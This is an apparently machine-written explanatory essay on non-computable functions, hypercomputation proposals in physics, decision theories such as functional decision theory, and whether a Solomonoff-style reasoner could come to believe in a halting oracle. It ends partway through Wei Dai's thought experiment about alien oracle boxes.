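# Non-computable worlds, and whether computable agents can care about them or influence them

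## What non-computable means, and what it would be to influence without causing

A fact or process is non-computable when it is well defined but no computer program could work it out, however much time and memory the program had. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that mathematics contains such things. Whether the physical world contains any is a separate question, as is whether other possible worlds do. We can also ask whether an agent that is itself a program can believe in a non-computable world, prefer one such world to another, or make any difference to what happens there. The answers depend partly on computability theory, whose basic results are undisputed, and partly on decision theory, where philosophers still disagree about the simplest cases.

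A halting oracle is a box that takes the text of any computer program and lights a green lamp if the program would eventually stop, or a red lamp if it would run for ever. It never errs. An oracle world is one whose laws allow such a box, or something stronger. Suppose a programmed agent lives in a different world, with no box and no channel to the oracle world. Could the agent have reason to believe in the lamps, or care which of them lights? Could it affect them? The last question is nonsense on one respectable theory of choice, but not on others.

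### Programs that never stop

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol. Its program is a finite table of rules. For each combination of current state and symbol under the reading head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine stops when it reaches a halting state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a two-state example that starts on a blank tape and prints alternating 0s and 1s forever.

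Turing also designed a universal machine, which takes the table of any other machine as text on its tape and reproduces that machine's behaviour step by step. So programs can operate on other programs. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step method can. An agent is computable if a Turing machine could produce all of the agent's choices from the same inputs.

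Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but no program can determine in every case whether one that is still running will ever halt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* sets out the proof in terms of functions on numbers, but it can also be given in terms of programs. Suppose a program H existed that took the text of any program p and any input x, always finished, and correctly printed "stops" or "never stops". Then a programmer could build another program, D, that takes the text of a program p and uses H to determine what p does when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H prints "stops", and stops if H prints "never stops". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H prints about it. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

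The same argument does not show that the box is impossible, because D would have to contain the box. A device containing the box is not an ordinary program, and the box's guarantee covers only ordinary programs. A halting oracle is a consistent idea, although no program can be one.

The proof also leaves each individual answer computable. For any one program, the right answer is either "stops" or "never stops", and some trivial program prints that answer. But no program can get all the infinitely many cases right, so the table of answers as a whole is non-computable.

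### The Busy Beaver function and Omega

Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver function in 1962 as a very simple example of a non-computable function. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes before halting, when started on a tape of zeros. A program that could compute BB(n) for every n could also decide whether any such machine halts, by running the machine for BB(n) steps and checking whether it has stopped. A computable upper bound on BB(n) would work just as well. Since no program can decide halting, no computable function can stay above BB(n) for every n.

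The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1990 a leading researcher on the problem predicted that nobody would ever prove the fifth. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is 47,176,870, using a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof) to establish whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. No general method worked for thirteen of them, so each needed its own proof. One of the thirteen enters a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps.

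One machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts only if it finds one. Anyone who proved the value of BB(748) could settle whether that machine halts, and so whether ZF is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. So, as Blanchard and colleagues note, ZF cannot establish the value of BB(748), even though it is a particular whole number.

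The other object is Omega, the probability that a universal computer eventually halts when its program is chosen by coin tosses, one for each bit the computer reads. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin introduced it in 1975. Each halting program of N bits contributes 1/2^N to Omega. Chaitin's *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* gives the example of a toy computer with only three halting programs, of 4, 6 and 6 bits, whose halting probability is 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/64, or 3/32. A real universal computer has infinitely many halting programs. The sum stays finite because the computer itself determines where a program ends, so no program is the beginning of a longer one. The exact value of Omega depends on the programming language, but its important properties do not.

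Omega encodes the answers to the halting problem as compactly as possible. Someone who had its first N binary digits could run all programs side by side, adding each program's contribution to a running total when it halts. Eventually the total would match those N digits. After that, no program of N bits or fewer that is still running can ever halt, because its contribution would push the total above Omega's true value. The N digits therefore determine which programs of up to N bits halt, though the time needed to find out grows faster than any computable function of N. Tadaki (2009) notes in *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems* that Omega and the halting problem are equivalent, meaning that a device with access to either could compute the other.

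### Oracles and degrees of non-computability

In the 1930s, Turing described oracle machines, which are ordinary Turing machines with an extra tape that already holds the answers to some class of questions. The machine can consult this tape at any step. The explainer *turing machine*, on the Alignment Forum, describes the oracle as a second hall of whiteboards on which a correct solution simply appears. What the machine can do depends on which questions the oracle covers.

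The same diagonal argument shows that the box with two lamps cannot always determine whether a program stops if that program may consult the box while it runs. A stronger box could, but it would have the same limit for programs that consult it, and so on without end. "Non-computable" therefore covers many levels of ever harder problems, and a world may have access to some levels and not others.

An ordinary program can still find some non-computable quantities in a weaker sense. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can keep issuing guesses that eventually settle on, or close in on, the right value. The simplest example is whether a given program halts. The guessing procedure starts with "never stops", runs the program, and switches to "stops" if it does. It changes its guess at most once and always ends up right, but nothing shows when a guess of "never stops" is final. BB(n) and Omega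 are also limit-computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare such procedures to an algorithm that a user can interrupt at any time for a provisional answer.

Logicians sort these problems by how many alternations of "there is" and "for every" it takes to state them. The result is the arithmetical hierarchy, and its first levels look like this:

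| Level | Form of the question | Example | What an ordinary program can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ1 (computable) | A finite check settles it | Is this number prime? | Answer every case |
| Σ1 | Is there a step at which something happens? | Does this program stop? | Confirm every "yes" |
| Π1 | Does something hold at every step? | Does this program run for ever? | Confirm every "no" |
| Δ2 (limit-computable) | What do the guesses settle on? | Is the tenth digit of Omega a 1, and likewise for every other digit? | Guess, and be right in the end |
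| Σ2 | Is there a bound beyond which something always holds? | Does this program stop on only finitely many inputs? | Some cases only |
| Π2 | For every input, is there a step? | Does this program stop on every input? | Some cases only |

The box with two lamps would answer every question in the second and third rows. In the last row, it could confirm a "no" by finding an input on which the program runs for ever, but it could not confirm every "yes". The step from the first row to the second is short. The logician Barry Cooper points out in *Definability in the Real Universe* (2011) that adding one quantifier to the down-to-earth description of a universal machine gives the definition of something no machine can compute.

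### Four things it is not

A function can be computable even if computing it would take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply, because the definition puts no limit on resources. The most common confusion is to treat functions that are only slow to compute as non-computable. The number BB(6), for example, is so large that nobody could write out its digits, but it is still computable because some program prints any single definite number.

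Randomness is also different from non-computability. Calude, Dinneen and Shu note in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* that every algorithmically random sequence is non-computable, but the converse fails. The halting problem shows why. Someone who is told only how many of a thousand programs halt, a number that fits in ten binary digits, can run all thousand side by side until that many have stopped, and then knows that the rest never will. The thousand answers compress into ten bits, so they are far from random, whereas Omega's digits do not compress. Genuine chance does not make a world an oracle world either. An endless run of fair coin tosses is almost certain to be non-computable, but the probabilities behind it are computable, and nobody can use it to look up whether a program halts.

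Chaos makes prediction fail for another reason. Tiny differences in the starting point grow until they dominate. Suppose we take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole part, and repeat. An error in the fortieth binary digit of the starting value overwhelms the result after about forty rounds. But if the starting value is exactly 1/3, the process alternates between 2/3 and 1/3 forever, which is easy to compute. If the starting value is Omega, the later states are non-computable, though only because Omega already is. Cooper mentions chaos among the places where incomputability might enter nature, but insists that mere complexity and incomputability call for different mathematics.

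A non-computable thing can still have a definition. BB(n) and Omega each have one a few sentences long. But any one language contains only as many definitions as there are whole numbers, and there are more real numbers than that, so most real numbers have no definition in the language. An agent that wants to care about Omega can therefore use its definition to single it out, but it can't do this for a number that its language cannot define.

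### Proving things about what one cannot compute

We can also reason from Omega's definition, for example to prove that Omega lies strictly between 0 and 1. It is greater than 0 because at least one program halts and adds a positive amount to it. It is less than 1 because at least one program loops forever. If that looping program is 20 bits long, coin tosses will produce it with probability 1/2^20, and the computer will then never halt. So Omega is at most 1 − 1/2^20. A program can check this short proof, or find it by searching systematically through proofs, without computing Omega.

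Calude and colleagues ran every program of up to 84 bits for one particular universal machine, proved that those still running after 100 instructions would never stop, and bounded the combined effect of all longer programs. This gave them the exact first 64 binary digits of that machine's halting probability, or Omega. They also cite Chaitin's theorem that ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can determine only finitely many digits of any Omega, if ZFC proves no false statements of arithmetic.

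So a computable agent can have exact, well-founded beliefs about a box it could never build. It can know that the green lamp would light for a program that prints one word and exits, and the red lamp for the machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1. For infinitely many other programs, it will have no proof either way.

### What a choice affects

Suppose the agent does have beliefs and preferences about the box. Whether any of its choices influences the lamps depends on what counts as influence. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In it, a transparent box, A, holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and has left B empty otherwise.

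Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good it would be to learn that the agent had done it. It picks the act *a* with the highest E(V | ACT = *a*), the expected value of the outcome given that the agent does *a*. An agent that takes only B expects $990,000, and one that takes both expects $11,000, so the theory recommends taking only B. On this view, a choice "affects" whatever it is evidence about.

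A causal decision theorist judges an act only by its effects, choosing the act with the highest E(V | do(ACT = *a*)), where "do" means changing the act and its physical effects while holding everything else fixed. The choice doesn't affect what is in B, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the chance that B is full. The causal theorist therefore takes both boxes and usually finds B empty.

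The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy has the same structure without a predictor. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent and her psychological twin in separate rooms, each choosing to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The twins reason identically but cannot communicate. Causal decision theory recommends defecting because nothing done in one room changes what happens in the other, so twins who both follow it get $1,000 each. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating because one twin's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other will cooperate too.

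Logical decision theories also recommend cooperating, but for a different reason. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on the same sum. Similarly, an agent can treat its choice as fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. A fact depends logically on the choice if assuming different outputs leads to different conclusions about that fact. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and count causal dependence as a special case of it.

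The family has three main members. In timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2010, the agent chooses as though it determines the output of the abstract computation it runs, and therefore the behaviour of every copy of it and the content of every accurate prediction about it. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent picks a policy, a rule for what to do on each possible observation, and judges that policy from the standpoint it had before observing anything. On this theory, a choice affects even situations that the agent's observations have ruled out. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory replaces the physical act in the causal formula with the output of the decision function. The agent maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*)), where P is its beliefs, G is its map of what depends on what, and x is what it has observed.

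A variant of Newcomb's problem shows the difference between choosing a policy and choosing a single act. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B only if she foresees that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, would leave the $1,000 in box A. An agent who sees that B is full loses $1,000 by leaving A. Causal and evidential decision theorists would therefore take both boxes, so the predictor seldom fills B for them. Updateless and functional decision theorists would leave the $1,000, because having that policy leads the predictor to fill B.

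Logical theories also part company with evidential theory where a correlation is just a correlation. Imagine that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Simple evidential reasoning says to refrain, since smoking would be bad news. Functional decision theory says to smoke, because the lesion does not compute or predict anyone's decision. (Some evidential theorists have repaired their view so that it also permits smoking, but the repaired version takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

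Causal theorists reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that their getting rich doesn't show their choice was rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a choice, whatever reasoning led to it, and that any agent is free to make that choice. The dispute continues, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) is an attempt to resolve it.

A more serious difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Soares concede, is that logic determines the output of an agent's decision function. Asking what would follow from a different output means reasoning from a mathematical falsehood, and there is no satisfactory general account of how to do that. Their formula avoids the problem by taking the map of logical dependences as given. That map is easy to draw for a twin in the next room, but drawing it may be the whole problem for a remote world with strange laws.

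Suppose somebody in the oracle world has the text of the agent's program, and gives the box with two lamps a program that runs a copy of the agent through the twin dilemma and stops only if the copy cooperates. The green lamp lights if the agent cooperates, and the red one if it defects. No signal passes between the worlds. A causal theorist will say that the agent affected nothing, while a logical decision theorist will say that its choice settled which lamp came on. Vladimir Nesov, who developed these ideas in online discussions of decision theory, calls such influence over any defined structure "ambient control". Acausal trade would need something like it in both directions. But an ordinary computer could also have run the copy, so the example does not show that a choice can influence the lamps in cases that only the box can decide.

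### Existence, belief, value and influence

The agent's relation to the box raises at least four separate questions. The first is whether an oracle world exists, which is a matter for physics, or for metaphysics if every mathematical structure counts as a world. The second is whether a computable agent could come to believe in one. The evidence for this would be ambiguous, because any finite record of lamps lighting correctly also fits some ordinary program with the answers stored in it.

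An agent may also never be able to tell whether it has got what it wants, even if its code defines that as a definite state of affairs. For example, it might want a program's lamp to be green when no available proof settles whether the program halts.

None of this implies influence. An agent could be right that the box exists and care a great deal about one lamp, yet have no choice that the lamp depends on. Or the lamp might depend on the agent's choice in a way the agent cannot work out. It would then affect the lamp without being able to steer it, that is, to push the outcome in a direction it can foresee. Influence in the logical sense also does not require existence. If the output of one definition depends on the output of another, it does so whether or not any world contains the things defined, though an agent that thinks no such world exists may see no reason to care.

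## Whether our own universe could be non-computable

If the laws of our universe allowed a halting oracle, we would not need to look for one in other possible worlds. Since the 1960s, physicists and logicians have suggested that non-computable processes might occur in, among other things, converging waves, rotating black holes and the brains of mathematicians. Most of these proposed processes do not amount to a halting oracle, for different reasons.

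### From clerks to physical systems

The Church–Turing thesis is about what people can calculate by following rules, so it leaves open whether our universe is computable. In 1936 a "computer" was a person with pencil and paper. According to Copeland and Shagrir's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (2019), the original claim was that a Turing machine can compute every function that an idealised human clerk can compute. Turing argued for this partly from the limits of clerks, such as how many symbols they can take in at a glance, and a black hole need not have those limits.

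One standard version of the physical Church–Turing thesis is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. This is called the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* contrasts it with the stronger "Total thesis" that a universal Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of the behaviour of any physical system. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory is a counterexample to the Total thesis, because a program can reproduce each step the computer takes, but no program can determine, for every input, whether the computer will ever stop. Many reports of "undecidability in physics" count against only the Total thesis.

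Copeland and Shagrir think that nobody yet knows whether the physical theses are true, and that physicists will have to find out. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) reports Konstantine Arkoudas's objection that computation requires someone to interpret physical states as symbols, and that interpretation is not a concept of physics. This may be a reason not to call a waterfall a computer, but whether a program could reproduce the waterfall's behaviour is still a question about physics.

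Toby Ord's *Hypercomputation* (2002) distinguishes universes in which non-computable processes merely occur from universes in which people can harness them. Even people who could harness such a process might not understand it well enough to compute a function they had chosen in advance. An oracle world, in the sense of the box with two lamps, requires a process that people can use to compute a chosen function.

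Robin Gandy proved in 1980 that a Turing machine can simulate any device that meets four conditions. Roughly, the device works in discrete steps, its parts come in a limited number of kinds and are not arbitrarily small, and influences within it travel at limited speed. A device that a Turing machine can't simulate must therefore break at least one of these conditions, and proposals for such devices usually do so by assuming something infinite. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) lists the requirements of these proposals, including infinite memory, infinitely many steps, infinitely precise measurement and an infinitely expanding universe.

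### Endless digits

Classical physics describes a particle's position with real numbers, and most real numbers are non-computable. Deutsch pointed out that a Turing machine therefore cannot simulate a classical system perfectly, which is why the thesis is stated in terms of degrees of accuracy. Chaotic systems can make the digits of a non-computable number observable. In the doubling process described earlier, each round reveals one more binary digit of the starting value, so anyone watching a particle that started at exactly Omega would see Omega's digits one after another.

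But an experimenter who wanted to place the particle at Omega would already need to know Omega's digits, and if a particle happened to be there, nothing would identify its position as Omega. A particle's position may not have infinitely many digits anyway. Wolfram's 1985 thesis depends on physical systems having only a finite density of information, and the theory of black-hole entropy suggests that they do.

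Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a subtler case in 1981, using the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions. Suppose a wave starts at rest, with height f(r) at distance r from a central point, and waves travel one unit of distance per unit of time. At time 1, the height at the centre is f(1) + f′(1), so it depends on the original wave's steepness at distance 1 as well as its height there.

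A simplified version of the construction builds f out of ripples. All programs run side by side, and each time one stops, we add a ripple that crosses zero at distance 1. If program number n is the kth to stop, its ripple has slope 1/2^n at the crossing and is nowhere higher than 1/2^k. Anyone can compute the height of f to any accuracy, because later ripples are too low to matter. The same method fails for the slope at distance 1, because a program with a small number may stop very late and still add a lot to it. The slope f′(1) is the sum of 1/2^n over all the programs that ever stop, so its nth binary digit is 1 if program n stops and 0 if it does not. Since f(1) is zero, the height of the wave at the centre at time 1 equals this sum, and its digits give the colour of every lamp.

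Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in 2002 that whether the later wave is computable depends on what counts as a computable starting wave. If the description must give slopes as well as heights to any desired accuracy, a program can compute the later wave. In the example above, the heights are computable but the slope at distance 1 is not, so the oracle was already present at time 0. The reply seems right as physics, because a wave's energy depends on its slopes, and two waves of nearly equal height can differ greatly in energy. The encyclopedia still leaves open whether such starting conditions are physically possible. Atoms would make it hard to build arbitrarily fine ripples, and reading the nth digit would require measuring a height to about one part in 2^n.

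Fluids can hold a whole computation in digits of this kind. *Universality in computable dynamical systems* (González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2025) reviews a construction by Cardona, Miranda, Peralta-Salas and Presas. It codes a Turing machine's state and tape as a single point on a disc, and one step of the machine as an area-preserving map from the disc to itself. It then gives a steady, frictionless flow in a three-dimensional space, in which a speck of fluid that leaves the disc at one point returns at the point coding the machine's next configuration. The speck reaches a certain region if and only if the machine halts, so no program can determine for every starting point whether it gets there. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) does something similar for fluids with viscosity.

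But this flow is only a computer made of fluid. A program can follow the speck one circuit at a time, so the flow can't solve the halting problem any more than a laptop can. It violates the Total thesis but not the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier example by Cristopher Moore, in which the computer is a single particle that bounces between mirrors in a box.

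### Endless time

An accelerating Turing machine takes one minute for its first step, half a minute for its second, a quarter of a minute for its third, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. Such a machine could run every step of the guessing procedure for the halting problem, and its guess after two minutes would be correct.

No known law lets a machine speed up without limit, but general relativity might give the same result with a machine that runs at normal speed. A Malament–Hogarth spacetime contains an event whose past includes a path along which a clock would tick forever. Suppose a computer follows this path while its programmer takes another route that reaches the event after a finite time by her own watch. The computer runs a program and signals to her if the program stops. If she reaches the event without receiving a signal, the program never stops.

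Mark Hogarth proposed computing in this way, and John Earman and John Norton examined its physics in 1993. In 2002 Gábor Etesi and István Németi described a version using a rotating black hole, in which the computer orbits outside while the programmer falls in. According to the standard equations for such a black hole, she can have received signals from the outside world's infinite future by the time she reaches the inner horizon. Németi and his colleagues maintain that this conflicts with no accepted scientific principle and that people might build such a computer some day.

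Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to the box with two lamps, and it would defeat Gandy's argument, because the device is discrete and deterministic. But the computer needs unlimited memory and energy, and it has to run forever without breaking down, since the programmer cannot distinguish a program that never stops from a computer that failed. The later a signal is sent, the more energy it has when it reaches her, with no upper limit. Small disturbances grow in the same way at the inner horizon, so the region she needs may not exist inside a real black hole. If black holes evaporate, as most physicists expect, this one will not last as long as the computation has to. Even if everything worked, she could not send the answer back out of the black hole.

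*Practical intractability* (2012) argues more generally that any mathematically precise version of the hypercomputation programme runs into physical impossibilities under current theories, so complaints about the infinities in particular designs understate the problem. That is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will build a hypercomputer, though current physics still lacks a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics.

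### Endless matter

Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, found non-computability in a question that physicists already cared about, which is whether a material has a spectral gap. The answer is important for the material's properties. The material is a square grid of N by N quantum particles, in which every particle interacts with its neighbours by the same fixed rule. Pérez-García's slides, also titled *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, define the grid's gap as Δ_N = λ1(N) − λ0(N), the difference between its two lowest energies. The material has a spectral gap if Δ_N exceeds some positive number c that is the same for every N.

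Cubitt and his two coauthors showed how to turn a program into an interaction rule, so that the grid's lowest-energy state records the program's run. Whether the material has a gap then depends on whether the program halts. An algorithm that could determine from any interaction rule whether the material has a gap would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Unlike in the wave example, the non-computability does not come from the starting data. Cubitt and other colleagues later proved that the answers remain uncomputable even when the material's adjustable parameter takes only computable values.

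Still, nobody could use a block of this material as an oracle. Every real sample has a definite N, and for any definite N a computer can work out the gap from a finite table of numbers. Only the gap in the limit of ever larger grids is uncomputable. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues conclude more generally that undecidability is a feature of the mathematical model, not of the physical system, and that an undecidable problem always has an infinity hidden somewhere in it. Cubitt and colleagues also admit that the models in the proof are artificial.

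In *an undecidable quantum physics problem*, the logician Richard Zach (2015) points out a corollary that any consistent axioms for mathematics that a program can list will leave unsettled whether certain materials have a gap. As with BB(748), this is a limit on proof and not on computation. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) separates the two limits for another property of quantum matter, roughly whether a single state can minimise every local energy term at once. An algorithm for that question exists, although the axioms do not supply a proof of the answer.

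### Chance and minds

Quantum mechanics involves chance, which Gandy's conditions exclude. Cooper reports that Cristian Calude and Karl Svozil built a model of quantum randomness on assumptions that most physicists accept, and showed that its outcomes are non-computable. Philosophers disagree over whether that refutes the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis. The answer depends on what counts as simulating a system such as a radioactive atom. No program can be relied on to reproduce the exact sequence of clicks the atom produces, but a program with access to coin tosses can produce clicks with the right probabilities.

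No machine that tosses fair coins can answer every halting question with at least a two-thirds chance of being right on each. If one could, an ordinary program could go through all the possible sequences of tosses, add up the probability of each answer, and stop once one answer's total passed one half. That program would always be right, which Turing proved impossible. Quantum computers can't solve the halting problem either. Deutsch, who invented the universal quantum computer, stated that it computes nothing that a Turing machine cannot, though it may be much faster.

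Roger Penrose thinks that the human mind uses non-computable physics. His argument, which extends one that the philosopher John Lucas published in 1961, begins by supposing that a mathematician's ability to prove things about numbers amounts to some consistent formal system F. Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that in effect means "F does not prove this sentence". If F is consistent, then G is true and F cannot prove it. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. Her ability therefore goes beyond F, and the same reasoning applies to any other such system. Penrose concludes that thought is non-computable and that the physics behind it must be too. He looks for this physics in the collapse of quantum states. He believes that gravity triggers this collapse, and he and Stuart Hameroff believe that the brain uses it.

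The argument fails because it assumes the mathematician can "see" that G is true. She can prove only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, she would have to know that F is consistent. If F described everything she can prove, it would be enormously complicated, and she might not recognise it as a description of herself, let alone know that it is consistent. She might also be inconsistent, since mathematicians make mistakes. Mathematicians do trust the standard axioms, but largely because about a century of use has turned up no contradiction, and a program could weigh that sort of evidence too. Penrose's argument therefore gives little reason to think that people are not computable agents.

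### The 2025 argument that the universe is not a simulation

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, use Penrose's ideas to argue that no computer could be running our universe. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system with a finite list of axioms and ordinary rules of inference, and require it to be consistent, able to express arithmetic, and able to account for all physical phenomena. Gödel's theorem then implies that the system cannot prove some true sentences. Faizal and colleagues take some of these to be physical facts, for example about the microscopic states of black holes, and conclude that reality contains something non-algorithmic. They represent it with an added predicate T(x), which picks out truths that no algorithm could list, and propose that nature realises this predicate much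 as it realises the geometry of general relativity. They argue that a simulation would have to leave T out because it would run on an algorithm.

The crucial step is the inference from "some statements about the universe are undecidable" to "no algorithm can produce the universe". Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, gives Conway's Game of Life as a counterexample. Each cell in the game's grid is alive or dead, and a simple rule fixes its next state from its present state and how many of its neighbours are alive. No algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it ever settles down, yet any laptop can run the game, because working out the next generation doesn't require knowing this. A commenter in the forum thread *Universe can't be a simulation?* (2025) made the same objection, and *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation* likewise reduces the dispute to whether limits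 on decision procedures imply limits on execution.

Any system strong enough for Gödel's theorem to apply can prove every true sentence of the form "after a million steps, this cell is alive", because the proof only has to write out the million steps. The sentences it cannot settle are about what happens at every step, or for every starting pattern. So if a computable step-by-step rule governs a universe, no fact about what happens at a particular place and time is undecidable.

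The physical examples that Faizal and colleagues offer don't show that our universe is non-computable. Two of them, whether a material has a spectral gap and whether a system of many particles settles into thermal equilibrium, are undecidable only for idealised infinite systems. For black holes they rely on a theorem of Chaitin's, which limits only proofs that a particular string is highly complex. They misstate it as showing that a formal system cannot decide any sentence whose complexity exceeds a certain bound. But the sentence "x = x", with a random billion-digit number in place of x, is extremely complex and has a one-line proof.

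Their conclusion also assumes that whoever ran the simulation had only ordinary computers. If our universe contained non-computable processes, someone in an oracle world might still be able to simulate it.

Redden writes that the Church–Turing thesis is the reason nobody has shown a hypercomputer to be physically realisable. This is a weak point in his case, because the thesis about what human clerks can compute has no such consequence, and the physical thesis is what is in dispute. He is more convincing when he says that Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process that cannot move to its next state without the answer to an undecidable question.

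### What could count as evidence

Even if a laboratory contained a non-computable process, its records would be finite, perhaps a million readings, each accurate to twelve digits. A program could reproduce those readings by containing the whole list, and better instruments or more readings would only make the program longer. Noise adds to the problem, because the margin of error around each reading contains infinitely many computable numbers. Whether a process is computable depends on how it would continue without end, so no finite set of measurements can rule out either a computable process or a non-computable one. Cooper suspects that a theorem, not yet proved, would explain why we have no procedure for verifying incomputability in nature.

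A device that appeared to answer halting questions would be evidence, though not proof, that our universe is non-computable. It would not have to be reliable. Ord points out that a device with only 51% accuracy on each digit of a non-computable number would be a usable hypermachine, at least if its errors are independent, since users could repeat each question and take the majority answer. Testers could start with machines whose behaviour is known from the proof of the fifth Busy Beaver number, then move on to programs that nobody has yet analysed, checking the device's answers as the programs halted or as proofs were found. A long run of correct answers would make it hard to believe that the device was using a stored list. But testers could check only the answers that can eventually be found by running programs or searching for proofs, so an extraordinarily fast ordinary computer would pass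 the same tests.

The other kind of evidence would come from theory. Physicists accept many things they cannot observe directly because a well-tested theory implies them, and a theory could imply non-computable quantities. In 1986 Robert Geroch and James Hartle described a possible example from quantum gravity. To predict a certain quantity, physicists would have to add up contributions from all possible four-dimensional shapes of the universe, counting each shape once, but no algorithm can always tell whether two descriptions give the same shape. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues note that the mathematics of quantum gravity was not developed enough to say exactly what the sum meant. But physicists could test a theory like this if they could work out some of its predictions by other means, and if it kept passing they would have some reason to believe the rest of the theory.

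The success of computable laws so far is weaker evidence for a computable universe than it looks. Cooper observes that scientists look for theories that let them calculate predictions, so they would tend to find computable laws even in a universe that also had non-computable ones. The best case for a non-computable universe would be a theory that predicts an oracle, together with a device built according to that theory that kept passing its tests. Wei Dai used a story about aliens who hand over a black box to raise the further question of whether a reasoner that is itself a program could ever be persuaded.

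## Whether a computable reasoner can believe in something non-computable

In Wei Dai's black-box story, from *is induction unformalizable?* (2005), an AI has to decide whether a box is a halting oracle. Its makers have given it the universal prior, a way of assigning probabilities that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and that can be the starting point for predicting any data. The prior gives simpler explanations higher probability, and every explanation it covers is a computer program. A halting oracle is not a program, so the prior seems to exclude the possibility that the box is an oracle.

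### The universal prior and its guarantee

Write the observations so far as a string x of 0s and 1s, and feed a universal computer with coin tosses in place of a program. The universal prior of x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|

The sum covers every program p whose output starts with x, where |p| is the length of p in bits. It leaves out any program that only adds bits to the end of one that already prints x. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

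Suppose x is a long row of 0s. A very short program can print 0s forever. A program that prints exactly this many 0s and then a 1 must encode the number of 0s, which takes more bits as the row grows, except for a few round numbers. So the reasoner expects another 0, and the probability it gives to a 1 falls towards zero.

The probabilities of a 0 and a 1 add up to slightly less than one, because some programs print x and then nothing more. Solomonoff corrected this by rescaling both probabilities at each step, and Leike and Hutter note that the rescaled version predicts just as well.

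Log loss is the usual way to score such a predictor. If it gave probability q to the symbol that occurred, its loss is log2(1/q) bits, which is one bit for q = 1/2, two bits for q = 1/4 and zero for q = 1. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give M(x), the probability of the whole string x, so the total loss on x is log2(1/M(x)).

Now take any computable rival, which gives each string x the probability μ(x). Some program of, say, L bits turns coin tosses into strings with exactly these probabilities. The coin tosses that we feed to the universal computer begin with that program with probability 2^−L, and if they do, the output begins with x with probability μ(x). Calling 2^−L the rival's weight, w, we get M(x) ≥ w·μ(x), and taking logarithms gives

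log2(1/M(x)) ≤ log2(1/μ(x)) + log2(1/w).

The dominance bound limits the universal prior's total loss to at most L bits more than the rival's, however much data there is. The proof requires no assumption about where the data come from, so the bound also holds in an oracle world.

If the data do come from a computable distribution, the prior has a stronger guarantee. Leike and Hutter report that its predictions then converge to the correct ones. They also report that if someone who knew the distribution would make E wrong guesses, a predictor using the prior is expected to make at most E plus a term of order √E.

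The universal prior M is non-computable. If a program could compute M, another program could use it to print, at every step, whichever symbol was less likely under M. M would then give the first t symbols of that sequence a probability of at most 2^−t. But the sequence would be computable, so its probability could never fall below some fixed positive weight w. A reasoner that used the universal prior exactly would therefore not be a computable agent, although a program can approach M(x) from below, as it can Omega.

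### The aliens' box

In Dai's story, aliens tell us that some laws of our universe are non-computable and that they can make boxes that solve the halting problem, at one query an hour. They give Earth a free sample and offer to sell more, on condition that nobody opens them. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. People are ready to buy, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. The AI assigns zero probability to the existence of halting oracles, so it concludes that the sample must have been right every time by chance.

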